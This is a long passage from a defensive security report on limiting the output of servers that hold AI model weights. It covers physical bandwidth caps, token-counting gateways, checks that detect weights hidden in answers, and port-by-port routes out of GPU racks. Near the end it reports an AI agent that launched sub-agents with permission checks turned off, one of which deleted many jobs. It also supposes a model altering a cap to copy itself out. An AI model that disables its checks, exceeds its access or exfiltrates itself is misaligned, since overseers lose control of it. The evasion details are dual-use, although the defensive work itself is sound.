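The SL5 draft sets out its output cap in control SC-7(10), "Prevent Exfiltration". The control's base text, taken from the US government's general catalogue of security controls, requires an organisation to prevent data theft and to test its defences as often as it sees fit. In the draft, Thiergart and colleagues add a requirement for "physical bandwidth limitation" on data leaving a Weight Enclave. This hard cap is meant to hold even if an attacker bypasses the other defences.

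The draft also calls this "hardware-enforced rate limiting", which could include a switch whose chip enforces a limit that an administrator can raise by changing a setting. The draft does not explicitly rule out such a switch, but the cap is meant to hold when other measures fail, which is a strong reason to choose a fixed link or device instead.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to work within a low cap. One is to put systems that exchange a lot of data with the model inside the enclave, so their traffic never crosses the boundary. The other is to shrink the output before it leaves. For example, the enclave can remove a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers, or send only a plan for an experiment, which a less capable model outside carries out.

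Each enclave must be in a single building or site. A developer may have several enclaves but may not connect them directly over a network. If a transfer exceeds the cap, staff must carry it on encrypted storage media with physical safeguards. A pocket-sized drive can hold all of DeepSeek-R1, so this exception needs strict controls of its own. Elsewhere, the draft requires two people to authorise critical operations involving protected models.

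The draft does not set a number for the cap. It tells organisations to choose a rate that makes theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales", given the size of the model and the threat, so two developers could both follow the draft with very different caps. It lists specific thresholds among its open questions, and also leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

The draft invites corrections, but this control does not seem to have changed since March. An unofficial web copy of the standard by the SL5 Task Force (2026), the non-profit behind the draft, is marked as updated on June 4, 2026 and is still numbered 0.1. Its page *Prevent Exfiltration* repeats the March wording of the guidance.

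### What a fixed limit costs

Loading a model from storage inside the enclave does not use the capped link. A model from another site has to arrive on physical media or through a fast inward link. Updating a model this way every few weeks is inconvenient but manageable.

Training across several sites is much harder because the sites have to exchange large model updates, and every update that leaves an enclave counts against that enclave's cap. At 1.44 megabytes per second, even the 100 gigabytes from the small DiLoCo test would take 19 hours to send.

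Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may make such training infeasible. They offer only one suggestion, which they call speculative. It is to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and have staff carry the updates between sites once a day. They also ask whether encrypted long-distance links could ever be safe enough against a state, which might allow a looser rule. Racks that only run finished models do not have this problem, so a developer could put fixed limits on those first.

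Growing demand usually doesn't require a higher limit per rack, because a company usually serves more customers by adding racks, and each new rack can have its own slow link. The required rate per rack rises only when the rack produces more text. This does happen. Cankaya's figures imply about 1,850 output tokens per second for each GPU that generates answers, while Sarbakysh and Moskvin assumed 10,000 for each GPU in their 72-GPU node. The operator can replace the slow link when installing faster servers, but cannot raise the limit for a sudden rush of customers.

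A single limit at the edge of the data centre would stop the racks' allowances from adding up, but it would have to be very high. Cankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 GPUs would send about 600 gigabits per second in OpenAI's format, enough to exfiltrate DeepSeek-R1's weights in nine seconds. Without the labels around each token, it would still take only about 19 minutes. Fixed limits are therefore useful around a rack or a small group of racks, and defenders have to keep the intruder from spreading to many groups.

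The equipment itself is cheap. Cankaya calculated the cost of active taps, which copy traffic for inspection as they pass it on, for all the links between a large data centre and the outside. Even with 100 times the estimated traffic, the site would need about 150 FPGAs and 300 optical transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals. Together, these would cost $885,000, just under 0.01% of the $9.3 billion that the research group Epoch AI estimated for xAI's Colossus 1 data centre.

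This estimate covers the materials for taps at the edge of the site, and Cankaya did not price devices that limit traffic. Limiters for each group of 256 GPUs would cost more in total, because a large site has hundreds of these groups. Cankaya puts the hardware for one tap at under $10,000 and the value of one group at about $10 million. If a limiter cost as much as a tap, it would add about 0.1% to the cost of the group.

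Outages could cost more than the hardware. All of a group's answers pass through its limiter, so a limiter failure can interrupt the service. A passive tap only splits off some of the light in a fibre, so it can stop recording without interrupting anything. Cankaya estimates that a group producing 50 billion tokens a day, at two dollars per million, earns $100,000 a day. The operator will want a spare limiter for each group, but the spare must not give the group a second output allowance.

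## Upstream gateways that count responses

A gateway can set limits that a switch cannot, because it knows which customer asked for an answer and how long the answer should be. It can read the traffic, since the encrypted connections from the customers and from the inference servers both end there. A gateway that enforces an output cap could handle each request like this:

1. A customer sends a prompt, an account key and a limit on the number of tokens in the answer.
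2. The gateway works out the largest answer that this limit allows and checks whether the customer's budget has room for it.
3. It sets that amount aside and forwards the prompt to an inference server.
4. It counts the answer as it arrives and closes the connection if the answer exceeds the limit.
5. It passes the answer on, charges the budget for the actual size and releases the rest.

### Limits that depend on the request

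The maximum size of an answer is its token limit multiplied by the size of a token. This limit is imprecise if the servers send text, because a token of English averages about four bytes but some tokens are much longer. The operator can instead have the servers send token numbers, which the gateway converts to text. Three bytes can represent 16.7 million different numbers, far more than a model's vocabulary needs. An answer of up to 500 tokens then takes at most 1,500 bytes, and the gateway can reject anything longer, as well as any number not in the vocabulary.

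The gateway can also block any response that doesn't match a request. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* recommends this rule because a thief would then need an outside accomplice to keep sending requests. The accomplice looks like a customer and is subject to the same budgets as other customers.

Commercial gateways already support such budgets, mainly to control costs. An example in *Rate limiting for LLMs*, part of the documentation for the AI gateway agentgateway, allows each user 60 requests per minute, each team 100,000 tokens per hour, and each user 20,000 tokens per hour for each model. Per-model budgets help against theft because a server can hide weights only in answers from the models it runs. An operator can set a tight budget for the most valuable model without restricting the others.

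A thief can get around budgets for individual customers by opening more accounts. Brown and colleagues assumed up to 200,000. With that many, the thief might also exploit a limit in agentgateway, which keeps at most 65,536 budgets per rule in memory and drops the least used. When it drops a customer's budget, that customer starts again with a full one. The operator therefore also needs a total budget for the whole fleet, which applies however many accounts the thief has.

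### Why the server must not supply the count

Many gateways do not count tokens themselves. For example, agentgateway reads the total from a "usage" field in the server's response. *AI token usage (proto)*, part of the documentation for the widely used open-source proxy Envoy, warns that such values are "provider-reported" and that Envoy does not verify them. Trusting this field is reasonable for billing honest usage, but an intruder who controls the inference server can send a megabyte of weights and report ten tokens.

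Some gateways fill in missing token counts, which protects only against accidental errors by the server. API7, a gateway vendor, documents a gateway that estimates the count if the reported one is missing or zero but accepts any other number, so it would accept a false count of one token. An example configuration in Envoy's *SSE-To-Metadata Filter*, which covers streamed responses, records zero tokens if Envoy cannot parse the response. A budget based on this record would count a deliberately malformed response as zero tokens.

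When a server streams an answer, agentgateway receives the token total only at the end and cannot interrupt the answer midway. If a customer with a 1,000-token budget gets a 1,200-token answer, the whole answer goes through and the gateway blocks only later requests. With an honest server, the excess is at most one ordinary answer, but a hostile server could make that answer long enough to contain the model's weights. A gateway that enforces an output cap must therefore count the bytes it receives and be able to stop an answer midway.

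### Sharing one budget among many gateways

A large service needs many gateways. If each had its own allowance, the total would grow with the number of gateways, as it does with servers and switch ports, so the gateways have to share one budget.

One solution is a central counter that every gateway checks. Envoy AI Gateway's *Usage-based Rate Limiting* describes this arrangement, with the counts stored in a shared Redis database. The gateway checks the budget when a request arrives but deducts usage only after the response, so all responses in progress when the budget runs out still go through. The operator can prevent this overshoot by reserving the maximum size of each response in advance.

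However, a central counter has to keep up with every request. If answers average 500 tokens, the 72-GPU node in the worked example produces 1,440 answers per second, and a thousand such nodes produce 1.44 million. Each request also has to wait for the counter's reply, and a counter outage affects every gateway.

The alternative is to lease part of the budget to each gateway, as Amazon's cloud database, DynamoDB, does. Elhemali, Gallagher and colleagues (2022) explain in *Amazon DynamoDB* that each request router keeps a local token bucket and makes its own decisions. Every few seconds, a router requests more credits from a central service, which estimates total consumption and gives the router its share for the next period. Unused credits expire, so a router cannot save them up.

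Leasing can let the fleet exceed its budget slightly. Suppose the central service adds up the usage that gateways report and stops issuing leases when the total reaches the budget B. If there are G gateways, each with at most one unreported lease of L bytes, then

total sent ≤ B + G × L

If 20 gateways share a budget of 700 gigabytes a day and each lease is 100 megabytes, the overshoot is at most two gigabytes, or 0.3% of the budget, and an average gateway needs a new lease about every four minutes. With leases of five gigabytes, the overshoot could reach 100 gigabytes, which is more than the 84-gigabyte compressed copy of DeepSeek-R1.

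The service can avoid the overshoot by subtracting each lease from the budget when issuing it, although up to G × L bytes may then go unused. Even so, if defenders detect a theft and set the budget to zero, the gateways can still send what remains of their leases, though short leases limit this loss too.

Envoy is developing a general protocol for leased quotas, but the protocol does not yet suit an output cap. According to Envoy's *Rate Limit Quota Service (RLQS) (proto)*, gateways report how many requests they have allowed, not how many bytes. If the central service sends an assignment without a limit, the gateway allows all requests. Envoy's *Rate Limit Quota (Work-In-Progress)* warns that the feature is not ready for use.

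### A gateway's exposure to the server

The main weakness of a gateway is that it has to interpret data from a server that an intruder may control. A switch chip reads a few fixed-size header fields, while a gateway handles encryption, web protocols and structured text of varying length. An intruder could exploit a bug in any of this code to take over the gateway, and could then ignore every budget and lease it enforces.

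According to Envoy's *Threat model*, its developers intend the core to withstand both hostile customers and hostile servers, but they make weaker promises for many extensions. They designed the extension that extracts token counts from responses to withstand untrusted customers, but it "assumes that the upstream", in this case the inference server, "is trusted" (*JSON Content Parser (proto)*). Envoy's security team does not yet support this feature.

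This does not mean the parser has a known flaw. Its developers built it for operators who trust their own servers, but an output cap has to work even when a server is hostile. Fixed-size token numbers would also help here, because the gateway could check them with a very simple program, which the operator could run separately from the code that handles customers' connections.

A gateway also can't limit data that leaves by another route, so the operator has to block every other route. The switch rule described earlier, which lets a server send data only to its gateway, blocks the most direct one.

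The same switch can limit the damage if the gateway is compromised. The gateway holds no weights, so an intruder who controls it still has to copy them from the inference servers. Suppose a gateway serves ten of the 72-GPU nodes and has a 400-gigabit-per-second connection. If nothing limits the links between the gateway and the nodes, the intruder can move the 671 gigabytes of DeepSeek-R1 through the gateway in about 13 seconds. If the switch caps each node at 1.44 megabytes per second, the theft takes about 13 hours.

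The switch's cap is cruder than the gateway's budgets, but it doesn't depend on the gateway's software or on anything the server reports. Elhemali and colleagues describe a similar precaution in DynamoDB. When Amazon introduced the central service, it kept the older token buckets on the storage machines "for defense-in-depth", so that one application could not use up a machine's resources.

### Checking whether the answers are honest

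Even a perfect count does not show whether the permitted bytes are real answers. A language model can usually continue a sentence in several plausible ways, and a compromised server can hide pieces of the model's weights in its choice of continuations. The text may look normal and still stay within every length budget.

One remedy is the sampling check described earlier, which Roy Rinberg and four co-authors published in November 2025 in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*. It relies on the way software picks each token. The model gives every possible token a score, and the software adds a pseudorandom number to each score and picks the highest total. The pseudorandom numbers come from a seed, so anyone with the same model, prompt and seed should get the same token. The check works as follows:

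1. The gateway records each prompt and answer, with the seed and the version of the model.
2. An isolated verification server picks some of these records at random.
3. It runs the prompt and the recorded answer through its own copy of the model in a single pass, which gives the scores at every position.
4. It uses the seed to work out which token the server should have picked at each position.
5. It looks for differences that ordinary computing noise is unlikely to explain.

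Some noise is unavoidable because computers round numbers, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of addition. GPUs change that order depending on how many requests they are handling. If two tokens have almost equal totals, the rounding can change which one is chosen. *DiFR* (2025), a companion work on the scoring method, therefore frames the check as a statistical test of whether harmless noise alone can explain the differences.

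Rinberg's team estimated how likely it was that noise had produced each token. They called a token safe if this likelihood was above a threshold. They called any other token "suspicious" if it was among the model's eight or so highest-ranked tokens, and "dangerous" if it was not.

#### The bound and the false-positive rate

The bound on hidden data comes from counting the tokens that the verifier would accept at each position. If it would accept k tokens, the server's choice among them can carry at most log₂ k bits. Usually only one token is acceptable, so the choice carries nothing. If two are acceptable, it can carry one bit. The sum over all positions is an upper limit that holds for any method of hiding data.

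The researchers tested this on four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters. They generated answers of up to 500 tokens to 500 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. The 0.5% limit mentioned earlier is for Qwen3-30B-A3B, the largest model.

The study's abstract gives a false positive rate below 10⁻², or 1%, but its introduction gives 10⁻² percent, or 0.01%. The rate applies to single tokens, so an honest answer of 500 tokens would contain about five false positives at 1%. At 0.01%, about one answer in twenty would contain one. At either rate, a busy service would produce too many for staff to investigate individually. The study leaves operators to decide how to combine the results for single tokens into an alarm.

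The bound may also be looser on a commercial service than in these tests, because answers there may vary more for harmless reasons, which gives a thief more room to hide data. When the researchers sent one prompt to OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same seed, the answers branched at about 5% of the points they reached. With Llama-3.1-8B on the researchers' own equipment, 0.2% of points branched.

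#### What checking costs

Checking an answer takes less computing than producing it, because the verifier processes all the tokens at once instead of one after another. The study estimates that hardware is three to five times as efficient when it processes tokens this way. Checking every answer would therefore need roughly a fifth to a third as much computing as generating the answers.

Checking a random sample takes much less work. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them, since 0.99 to the power of 460 is about 0.01. To include at least 100 with the same confidence, the verifier needs 12,460 answers, which the node in the worked example produces in about nine seconds. If a thief hides data in only 0.01% of answers, the verifier must check about a hundred times as many, but the theft also takes a hundred times as long.

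For the method to work, the gateway has to keep the records, because a compromised server could log an honest answer and send a different one. The intruder must not be able to influence the seeds or predict which answers the verifier will check. The verification server is another target because it has its own copy of the weights, but it needs to send out only its verdicts, so the operator can cap its output far more tightly than an inference server's.

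The check detects a theft but doesn't stop it unless something acts on the result. The gateway could hold each answer until the verifier has approved it, though this would delay answers to customers. The study also suggests lowering the limits on suspicious accounts and isolating servers that repeatedly fail the check.

#### A better alarm

Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, tested a rule that raises an alarm at the first "dangerous" token. On four models, the rule raised false alarms in at least 98% of simulated series of 250 honest answers, because harmless noise occasionally affected a token that the model rated low. It also missed every attack by an intruder who did not know the seed, because that intruder used only tokens that the model rated highly, which the rule never calls dangerous.

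Their replacement collects evidence over many answers. For each answer, it records whether a token differs from the expected one at a position where the two leading candidates were not close, since noise rarely explains such a difference. The evidence starts at 1, and after each answer the monitor multiplies it by

1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains such a difference and 0 otherwise. q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one. λ, which is based only on earlier answers, sets how strongly the monitor reacts. The monitor runs seven versions with different definitions of "close" and averages them.

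The alarm goes off when the evidence reaches 200. If the server is honest, the evidence does not grow on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 200 is at most 1 in 200, or 0.5%. Allowing another 0.5% for error in estimating q brings the chance of any false alarm to at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

This alarm caught every simulated attack by an intruder without the seed, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. An intruder who knows the seed can change tokens only where the leading candidates are nearly tied, which is also where noise changes them. On Qwen3-32B, the alarm caught such an attack at 0.026 bits per token after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, where honest answers contain more differences, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. A real theft would involve far more than 250 answers, but the evidence does not build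 up if the thief's changes stay within the honest rate.

At 0.030 bits per token, the 72-GPU node would leak about 2.7 kilobytes per second if the thief received all its answers. At that rate, copying DeepSeek-R1 would take almost eight years. A thief who controlled a thousand nodes but received 0.2% of their answers, the share of users that Brown and colleagues assumed, would need almost four years to copy the full weights and about six months for the 84-gigabyte copy.

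These results depend on the operator making a baseline estimate of q from answers produced before any break-in, because an intruder who is already present could raise the estimate and gain more room to hide data. A change in the hardware, serving software or kinds of prompts customers send may require a new baseline.

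## Covering every link out of the server

A DPU, a switch or a gateway limits only the traffic that passes through it. Rinberg and colleagues state the principle behind every output cap, which is that if only ten gigabytes leave a data centre, a thief cannot have stolen more than ten, whatever the method of attack. This applies to the total across all routes, so a server with one capped port and one forgotten port is effectively uncapped. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* therefore recommends restricting and monitoring every outbound channel, so the operator first needs a list of them.

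### The ports on one server

Lenovo sells a version of NVIDIA's GB300 NVL72, a rack of 18 server trays with four GPUs each. The table draws on Lenovo's *Compute tray front view* and *Technical specifications*. Its last column shows how long a thief would need to copy the 671 gigabytes of DeepSeek-R1 through a single port at full speed.

| Ports on one tray | Speed of each | Purpose | What can meter it outside the host | Time to copy 671 GB |
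|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two QSFP | 400 gigabits per second | Front-end and storage traffic | The DPU, then the front-end switch | 13 seconds |
| Four OSFP | 800 gigabits per second | Back-end fabric | The fabric's switches, but not the DPU | 7 seconds |
| RJ-45, host | 1 gigabit per second | Network connection for the host's operating system | The management switch | 1.5 hours |
| RJ-45, DPU | 1 gigabit per second | Managing the DPU | The management switch | 1.5 hours |
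| RJ-45, BMC | 1 gigabit per second at most | Power, monitoring and firmware | The management switch | 1.5 hours |
| Micro-USB | Typically 115,200 bits per second | Serial console for debugging | Nothing | 1.8 years |
| USB 3.0 | 5 gigabits per second | Keyboards, drives and other devices | Nothing | 18 minutes |
| Eight drive bays | 4 terabytes per drive | Storage | Nothing | One drive holds five copies |

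The host's own RJ-45 port is the easiest link to overlook because it looks like a minor management port. It is an ordinary network connection that the host's operating system controls. Its traffic bypasses the DPU, so even a perfectly configured DPU would not count it. If the operator connects this port on all 18 trays, they can together send 18 gigabits per second, enough to copy the model in five minutes.

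NVIDIA lists a similar ten-gigabit-per-second port on its DGX B300, a single server with eight GPUs. A thief could copy the model through it in nine minutes. The DGX B300 also has two DPUs, so if each enforces the full cap separately, the server can send twice as much as the operator intended.

NVIDIA's BMC offers a remote screen and remote storage, so its port carries data as well as commands. The operator should therefore meter this port as well as protect it, since it can also be used to control the server.

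On the GB300, only the fabric's switches can limit the four back-end ports from outside the host. On the newer Vera Rubin machines, NVIDIA gives the DPU control of the back-end cards as well. The GPUs also exchange data over NVLink, which uses separate, fast connections at the back of the tray. The NVLink connections end at switch trays in the same rack, so a thief could use them to move weights between trays but not out of the rack.

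The switch trays also have management ports. According to NVIDIA's *Key Components of the DGX SuperPOD*, the previous version of the rack, the GB200, has nine switch trays with three RJ-45 management ports each. If a GB300 rack has the same number, its switch trays and server trays have 81 RJ-45 ports in total. Lenovo's management switch has only 48 ports for such connections, so a fully cabled rack needs at least two switches. Each switch has four uplinks of 100 gigabits per second, more than enough for all 48 one-gigabit ports to send at full speed. Without limits, those ports could together carry the whole model out in under two minutes.

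Network equipment cannot meter the USB port, the drive bays or the monitor connector. A thief normally needs someone at the rack to use them, so the operator has to rely on locks, port blockers and cameras. If the operator has connected the serial port to a console server, a machine that lets administrators reach many serial ports remotely, the serial port is another network route, although a slow one.

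### Where the cables lead

A fast port is safe if nothing it connects to can pass the data on. But in a typical AI cluster, most ports lead to a network with a route out.

NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* describes a reference design for clusters of its Rubin NVL8 servers. Traffic between GPUs has its own network. Ethernet carries storage traffic, in-band management traffic (through the host's ordinary network connection) and out-of-band management traffic (through the BMCs). The design separates these three with VXLAN, which labels packets so that several virtual networks can share the same switches.

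The customer supplies three connections to the cluster: a main uplink, a separate uplink for out-of-band management, and a connection to user storage. The cluster also announces routes to both management networks, so machines on the customer's network can route traffic to them. A cap on the main uplink alone would leave the other two connections uncapped.

NVIDIA calls the out-of-band network physically isolated, but the same page lists it among the virtual networks that share a physical network, so an operator should check the cabling before treating it as separate. The corresponding page for the DGX B300, also titled *Network Fabrics*, says that the management networks share switches and recommends at least two links of 100 gigabits per second to the customer's network. Over two such links, a thief could copy DeepSeek-R1 in 27 seconds.

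Virtual separation is useful, but anyone who can reconfigure a shared switch can join two networks without touching a cable. Cankaya argues that the location of a wire gives stronger assurance than the addresses and labels in packets, and warns that AI data centres have no standard layout. Some keep storage apart from the front-end network, and others combine the two.

Even the separate network between GPUs is not completely sealed, because management servers connect to its switches in both NVIDIA designs. If one of these servers is also connected to a management network, data could leave through that server, so the operator has to include it in the list of routes.

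### The minimum cut

Once the operator knows where every cable leads, the most that a thief can send is a matter of addition. Imagine a line around all the machines that hold the weights, with the outside world on the other side. Everything a thief sends out has to cross this line, so

thief's rate ≤ total outward capacity of the links that cross the line

The line may also enclose machines that hold no weights, such as a switch or a storage server. Every possible line gives a valid upper limit, and the one with the smallest total gives the tightest limit. Mathematicians call this smallest total the minimum cut.

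No lower limit is possible in general, because if the thief can use every machine along the way, some combination of routes can carry exactly as much data as the minimum cut allows. This result, the max-flow min-cut theorem, grew out of work in the 1950s on how much traffic a railway network could carry.

Applying it to a cap requires counting only outward capacity, so a data diode that points towards the servers adds nothing to the total. A limit counts only if the attacker cannot lift it. An attacker with root on the host can remove a one-megabit cap set in the host's kernel, so a 400-gigabit port with that cap still has a capacity of 400 gigabits per second.

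#### Eight servers and a storage gateway

Suppose eight servers hold DeepSeek-R1 and share a back-end fabric. The switch limits each server's front-end port to 10 megabits (1.25 megabytes) per second, and data can leave the group only through these ports. Together, the eight ports can send out at most 80 megabits per second, so a thief who controls all eight servers needs about 18.6 hours to copy the model's 671 gigabytes.

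Now suppose that the fabric also connects to a storage gateway, a machine that copies the cluster's files to another site over an uncapped link of one gigabit per second. A line around the servers alone now crosses their fabric connections too, which can carry thousands of gigabits per second, so it gives no useful limit. A line around the servers and the storage gateway crosses the eight front-end ports and the gateway's outside link:

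8 × 10 megabits + 1,000 megabits = 1,080 megabits per second

The theft now takes about 83 minutes. All eight caps still work as intended, but more than 90% of the stolen data leaves through the storage gateway. The thief might not have to break into the gateway. If the gateway automatically backs up new files to the other site, a compromised server only has to save the weights as a file, although the thief then needs access to the backup.

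Tightening the existing caps would hardly help. If the operator cut each front-end port to one megabit per second, customers would have a tenth of their current bandwidth, but the theft would take only six minutes longer. The operator has to deal with the storage gateway's link.

### Closing the gap

There are several ways to do this, and they differ in what they cost and what could undo them.

The operator can cap the whole group by routing the front-end traffic and the storage gateway's outside link through one enforcer with a limit of 80 megabits per second, which brings the time needed for the theft back to 18.6 hours. Backups then compete with customers' answers for that bandwidth. The enforcer also limits any link that someone later adds inside the group, but not a new cable that bypasses the enforcer.

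Unplugging the storage gateway's outside cable has the same effect on the total and leaves all 80 megabits for customers. Staff then have to move backups another way, such as on encrypted drives. Disabling the port with a command is more convenient but less secure, because an intruder with the right account can enable it again.

Operators can remove ports that the service does not need, such as the host's RJ-45 port if administrators can work through the front-end network. They can also remove the hardware for radio links. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues bans wireless devices from the rooms that hold protected systems and requires staff to remove or disable wireless hardware in all other equipment there.

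**The operator can physically separate the back-end fabric** by giving it its own switches, with cables only to the eight servers, and connecting the storage gateway to another network. The servers still need a route to storage to load models, but that route then uses a link that can have a low cap. GPUs must exchange data quickly in both directions, while an inference server mostly reads from storage and writes little, so limiting what the servers send to storage would do little harm to the service. According to Cankaya, separation also leaves fewer paths to cover.

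**Checking the cabling against an inventory** can reveal links that the operator's sum left out, though it doesn't reduce the total capacity. A useful inventory lists every port on every machine in the group, where its cable should end and which enforcer meters it. It has to include switches, storage machines and power equipment, because all of these have management ports in NVIDIA's designs.

The operator can automate part of the check, because switches report which of their ports have a live connection. But a cable that runs directly from a server's spare port to another machine bypasses the switches, and an intruder with root access can make the server report that the port is empty. Someone therefore has to inspect the racks for such cables from time to time.

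Between inspections, it helps to compare traffic counts at two points, a method Cankaya suggests for detecting unexpected routes. If the servers' front-end ports sent more traffic than the enforcer at the group's boundary counted, the extra traffic either stayed inside the group or left through an exit missing from the inventory.

In *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, Redwood Research proposed a building with few links to inventory. People, electricity and data cables would all enter through one entrance, and the rest of the exterior would be thick concrete with shielding against radio signals. Staff would be searched on the way out, and several independent monitors would count the data on the outgoing cables. This would be expensive to add to an existing data centre, but an operator can apply the same idea to a single room or a locked rack.

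### Per-server and group boundaries

The operator can put a boundary around each server or around a whole group. Each tray in the GB300 rack has nine network ports, not counting NVLink, which makes 162 in the rack. To cover each tray separately, the operator would have to meter or remove all 162 ports. With a boundary around the rack, the operator only has to cover the cables that leave it.

A group boundary also suits large models, because a low cap on the back-end fabric would halt them. All the servers that share a model's work must therefore be inside the same boundary. Caps on the front-end ports do not isolate these servers from each other, so a thief who controls several servers can copy the weights between them and use all their output allowances.

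Servers inside a group boundary, however, can pool their allowance without any such effort. If the only limit in the example is 80 megabits per second for all eight servers, an intruder on one server can use all of it and finish in 18.6 hours. If each server is capped at 10 megabits per second, the same intruder needs 6.2 days and has to break into more servers to go faster.

The operator can cap both the individual servers and the group. Suppose the eight servers rarely reach their peaks together, so the group needs only 50 megabits per second. If the operator caps the group at that rate and keeps the cap of 10 megabits per second on each server, an intruder on one server needs 6.2 days, and an intruder on all eight needs about 30 hours. The counts for each server also help investigators find the source of the extra traffic.

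If the model fits in one server, the operator can leave the back-end ports empty, which gives each server its own boundary. NVIDIA's DGX B300 has 2.3 terabytes of GPU memory, more than three times the size of DeepSeek-R1. Without a back-end fabric, an intruder on one server would have to break into neighbouring servers by another route to use their allowances. The operator gives up the efficiency of spreading a model over many servers, and a model of several terabytes may not fit in one.

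Boundaries can also be nested. Redwood Research proposed adding an intermediate data centre, for the developer's own researchers, between the inner and outer ones in its compression scheme. Both the inner and intermediate centres would have upload limits, so the researchers could use the model heavily without sending much to the outside world. Brown and colleagues likewise suggest limiting transfers between a system's internal components. Such limits are harder to apply where the servers that hold the weights need fast connections to those that assemble images and audio.

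Wherever the boundary is drawn, some legitimate traffic besides customers' answers will cross it. Telemetry, the routine measurements that machines send to monitoring systems, needs its own small allowance so that a thief cannot hide stolen data among the measurements. Crash dumps, the copies of a failed program's memory saved for engineers, can be as large as the model and may contain its weights, so they should normally stay inside the boundary.

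Cache transfers are the hardest to accommodate. Some services process the prompt on one group of GPUs and write the answer on another, so the first group has to send its intermediate results, the cache, to the second. In *Prefill-as-a-Service* (2026), the Chinese AI company Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University propose doing this between data centres. They calculate that a group of 512 GPUs would need to send about 170 gigabits per second with one model and 3.8 terabits per second with another. At the lower rate, someone could copy DeepSeek-R1's weights out in 32 seconds, so an operator who wants a low cap has to keep both groups inside the same boundary.

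## Separating control of the enforcer from control of the server

Someone must be able to adjust a cap when traffic grows or equipment changes, so an enforcer outside the host is only as independent as the accounts, networks and software people use to configure it.

### The route of one change

Suppose an operator installs faster serving software and wants to raise the cap on the 72-GPU node in the worked example from 1.44 to 2 megabytes per second. A typical change takes six steps, and at each one, control of the GPU servers might also give control of the cap:

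1. An engineer edits the limit on a laptop. If the engineer also administers GPU servers from that laptop, malware on it can reach both.
2. The engineer logs in. If one account covers the servers and the switch, a thief who steals a password or an open session can use it on both.
3. A colleague approves the change in a code repository. If the GPU servers' administrators can approve changes there, an intruder with two of their accounts can raise the cap by the official route.
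4. An automation system reads the new limit and logs in to the switch. If the same system installs software on the GPU servers, an intruder who takes it over has credentials for both and can skip the approval.
5. The command crosses the management network. If the servers' BMCs use this network too, an intruder who controls a BMC can contact the switch.
6. The switch checks the account and applies the limit. If it also accepts logins through its data ports, an intruder can try stolen passwords directly from a GPU server.

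An intruder needs a weakness at only one of these steps. For instance, separate laptops and accounts achieve little if one automation system stores the passwords for everything.

### Management networks

Out-of-band management means configuring devices over a different path from the one that carries their ordinary traffic. The US National Security Agency's *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) describes a range of such paths, from virtual tunnels over the same cables to a physically separate network.

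More recent official advice favours physical separation. In December 2024, after groups linked to China had broken into major telecommunications companies, six agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada and New Zealand, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), issued *Enhanced Visibility and Hardening Guidance for Communications Infrastructure*. The agencies tell operators to build a physically separate management network, configure devices only from that network, and block management connections from one device to another.

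The rule against connections between devices is especially important for an output cap. An ordinary management network connects the switches, the DPUs and the GPU servers' BMCs, so an intruder who takes over one BMC is on the network used to configure the enforcer. The operator can set the management switch so that each BMC can contact only the management server. A separate management network for the enforcers, with no GPU server attached, is safer still.

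Operators often build these networks mainly for reasons other than security. Cisco's *Out of band best practices* (2025) treats them as a way to reach equipment during an outage. For that purpose, operators often add a separate internet or mobile connection, which an attacker could use to break in or a thief could use to send data out without the output limit.

The operator also has to turn off configuration through the data network. iTnews' *CISA bans remote management of network devices* reported that in 2023 CISA gave US government agencies 14 days to deal with management interfaces reachable from the internet. The order covered switches, proxies and the remote management interfaces of servers. It was aimed at attackers on the internet, but an operator enforcing an output cap has to treat the GPU servers as hostile too. The enforcer should therefore refuse remote logins, web administration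 and SNMP, a common protocol for monitoring and configuring network devices, on every port that faces those servers. SNMP abuse is still a concern, and in July 2026 NSA published guidance on reducing it.

A switch rule that lets each server send data only to its gateway may not block these logins. Some switches apply one set of rules to traffic passing through them and another to packets addressed to them, so the operator has to check both.

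### Accounts and credentials

Ideally, nobody who administers the GPU servers has an account on the enforcer. If a small team needs the same people to do both jobs, each person needs two accounts with different security keys, preferably used from different laptops. Nobody should store the enforcer's credentials on a GPU server, even in a backup or an old script.

Single sign-on, which lets staff use one login for many systems, can undo this separation. An intruder who gains administrator access to the sign-on system can reset the login of anyone who administers the enforcer. The enforcer can keep its own list of accounts instead, but then someone has to remember to delete a departing colleague's account.

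In February 2026, Anthropic listed several controls that make stolen credentials less useful. Staff log in with hardware security keys, and only approved company devices can log in to systems that contain weights. Users of privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Anthropic's systems also reject operations on sensitive resources when the request comes from outside approved network locations, even if the credentials are valid. An operator who used this last control to protect a cap would have to leave the GPU servers' network off the approved list.

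AI agents that do administrative work need the same separation. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's August 2026 risk report describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Outdated instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted a large number of jobs. Automated monitoring did not cover the agents, and staff learned of them only because of the deletion. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. An agent with access to the enforcer could change a cap through a similar mistake, or deliberately if the model were trying to copy itself off the server.

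### Two-person approval

Requiring two people to approve each change protects against one dishonest employee or one stolen account. *NIST SP 800-53*, the US government's general catalogue of security controls, includes a control, CM-5(4), that requires two people to authorise configuration changes to whichever components the organisation selects, which could include an enforcer.

AI developers' publications about two-person approval mostly concern access to model weights. In May 2025, Anthropic described a system in which an employee who needs this access logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, and a second person approves the request at that time. The permission expires automatically. Separate rules cover changes to code repositories that contain model weights or security infrastructure. Every change needs a cryptographic signature, some changes need additional reviews,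 and particular teams own the most important files.

The table shows what each published measure covers and what an operator would need to do to extend it to an output cap.

| Measure | Documented scope | What a cap would require |
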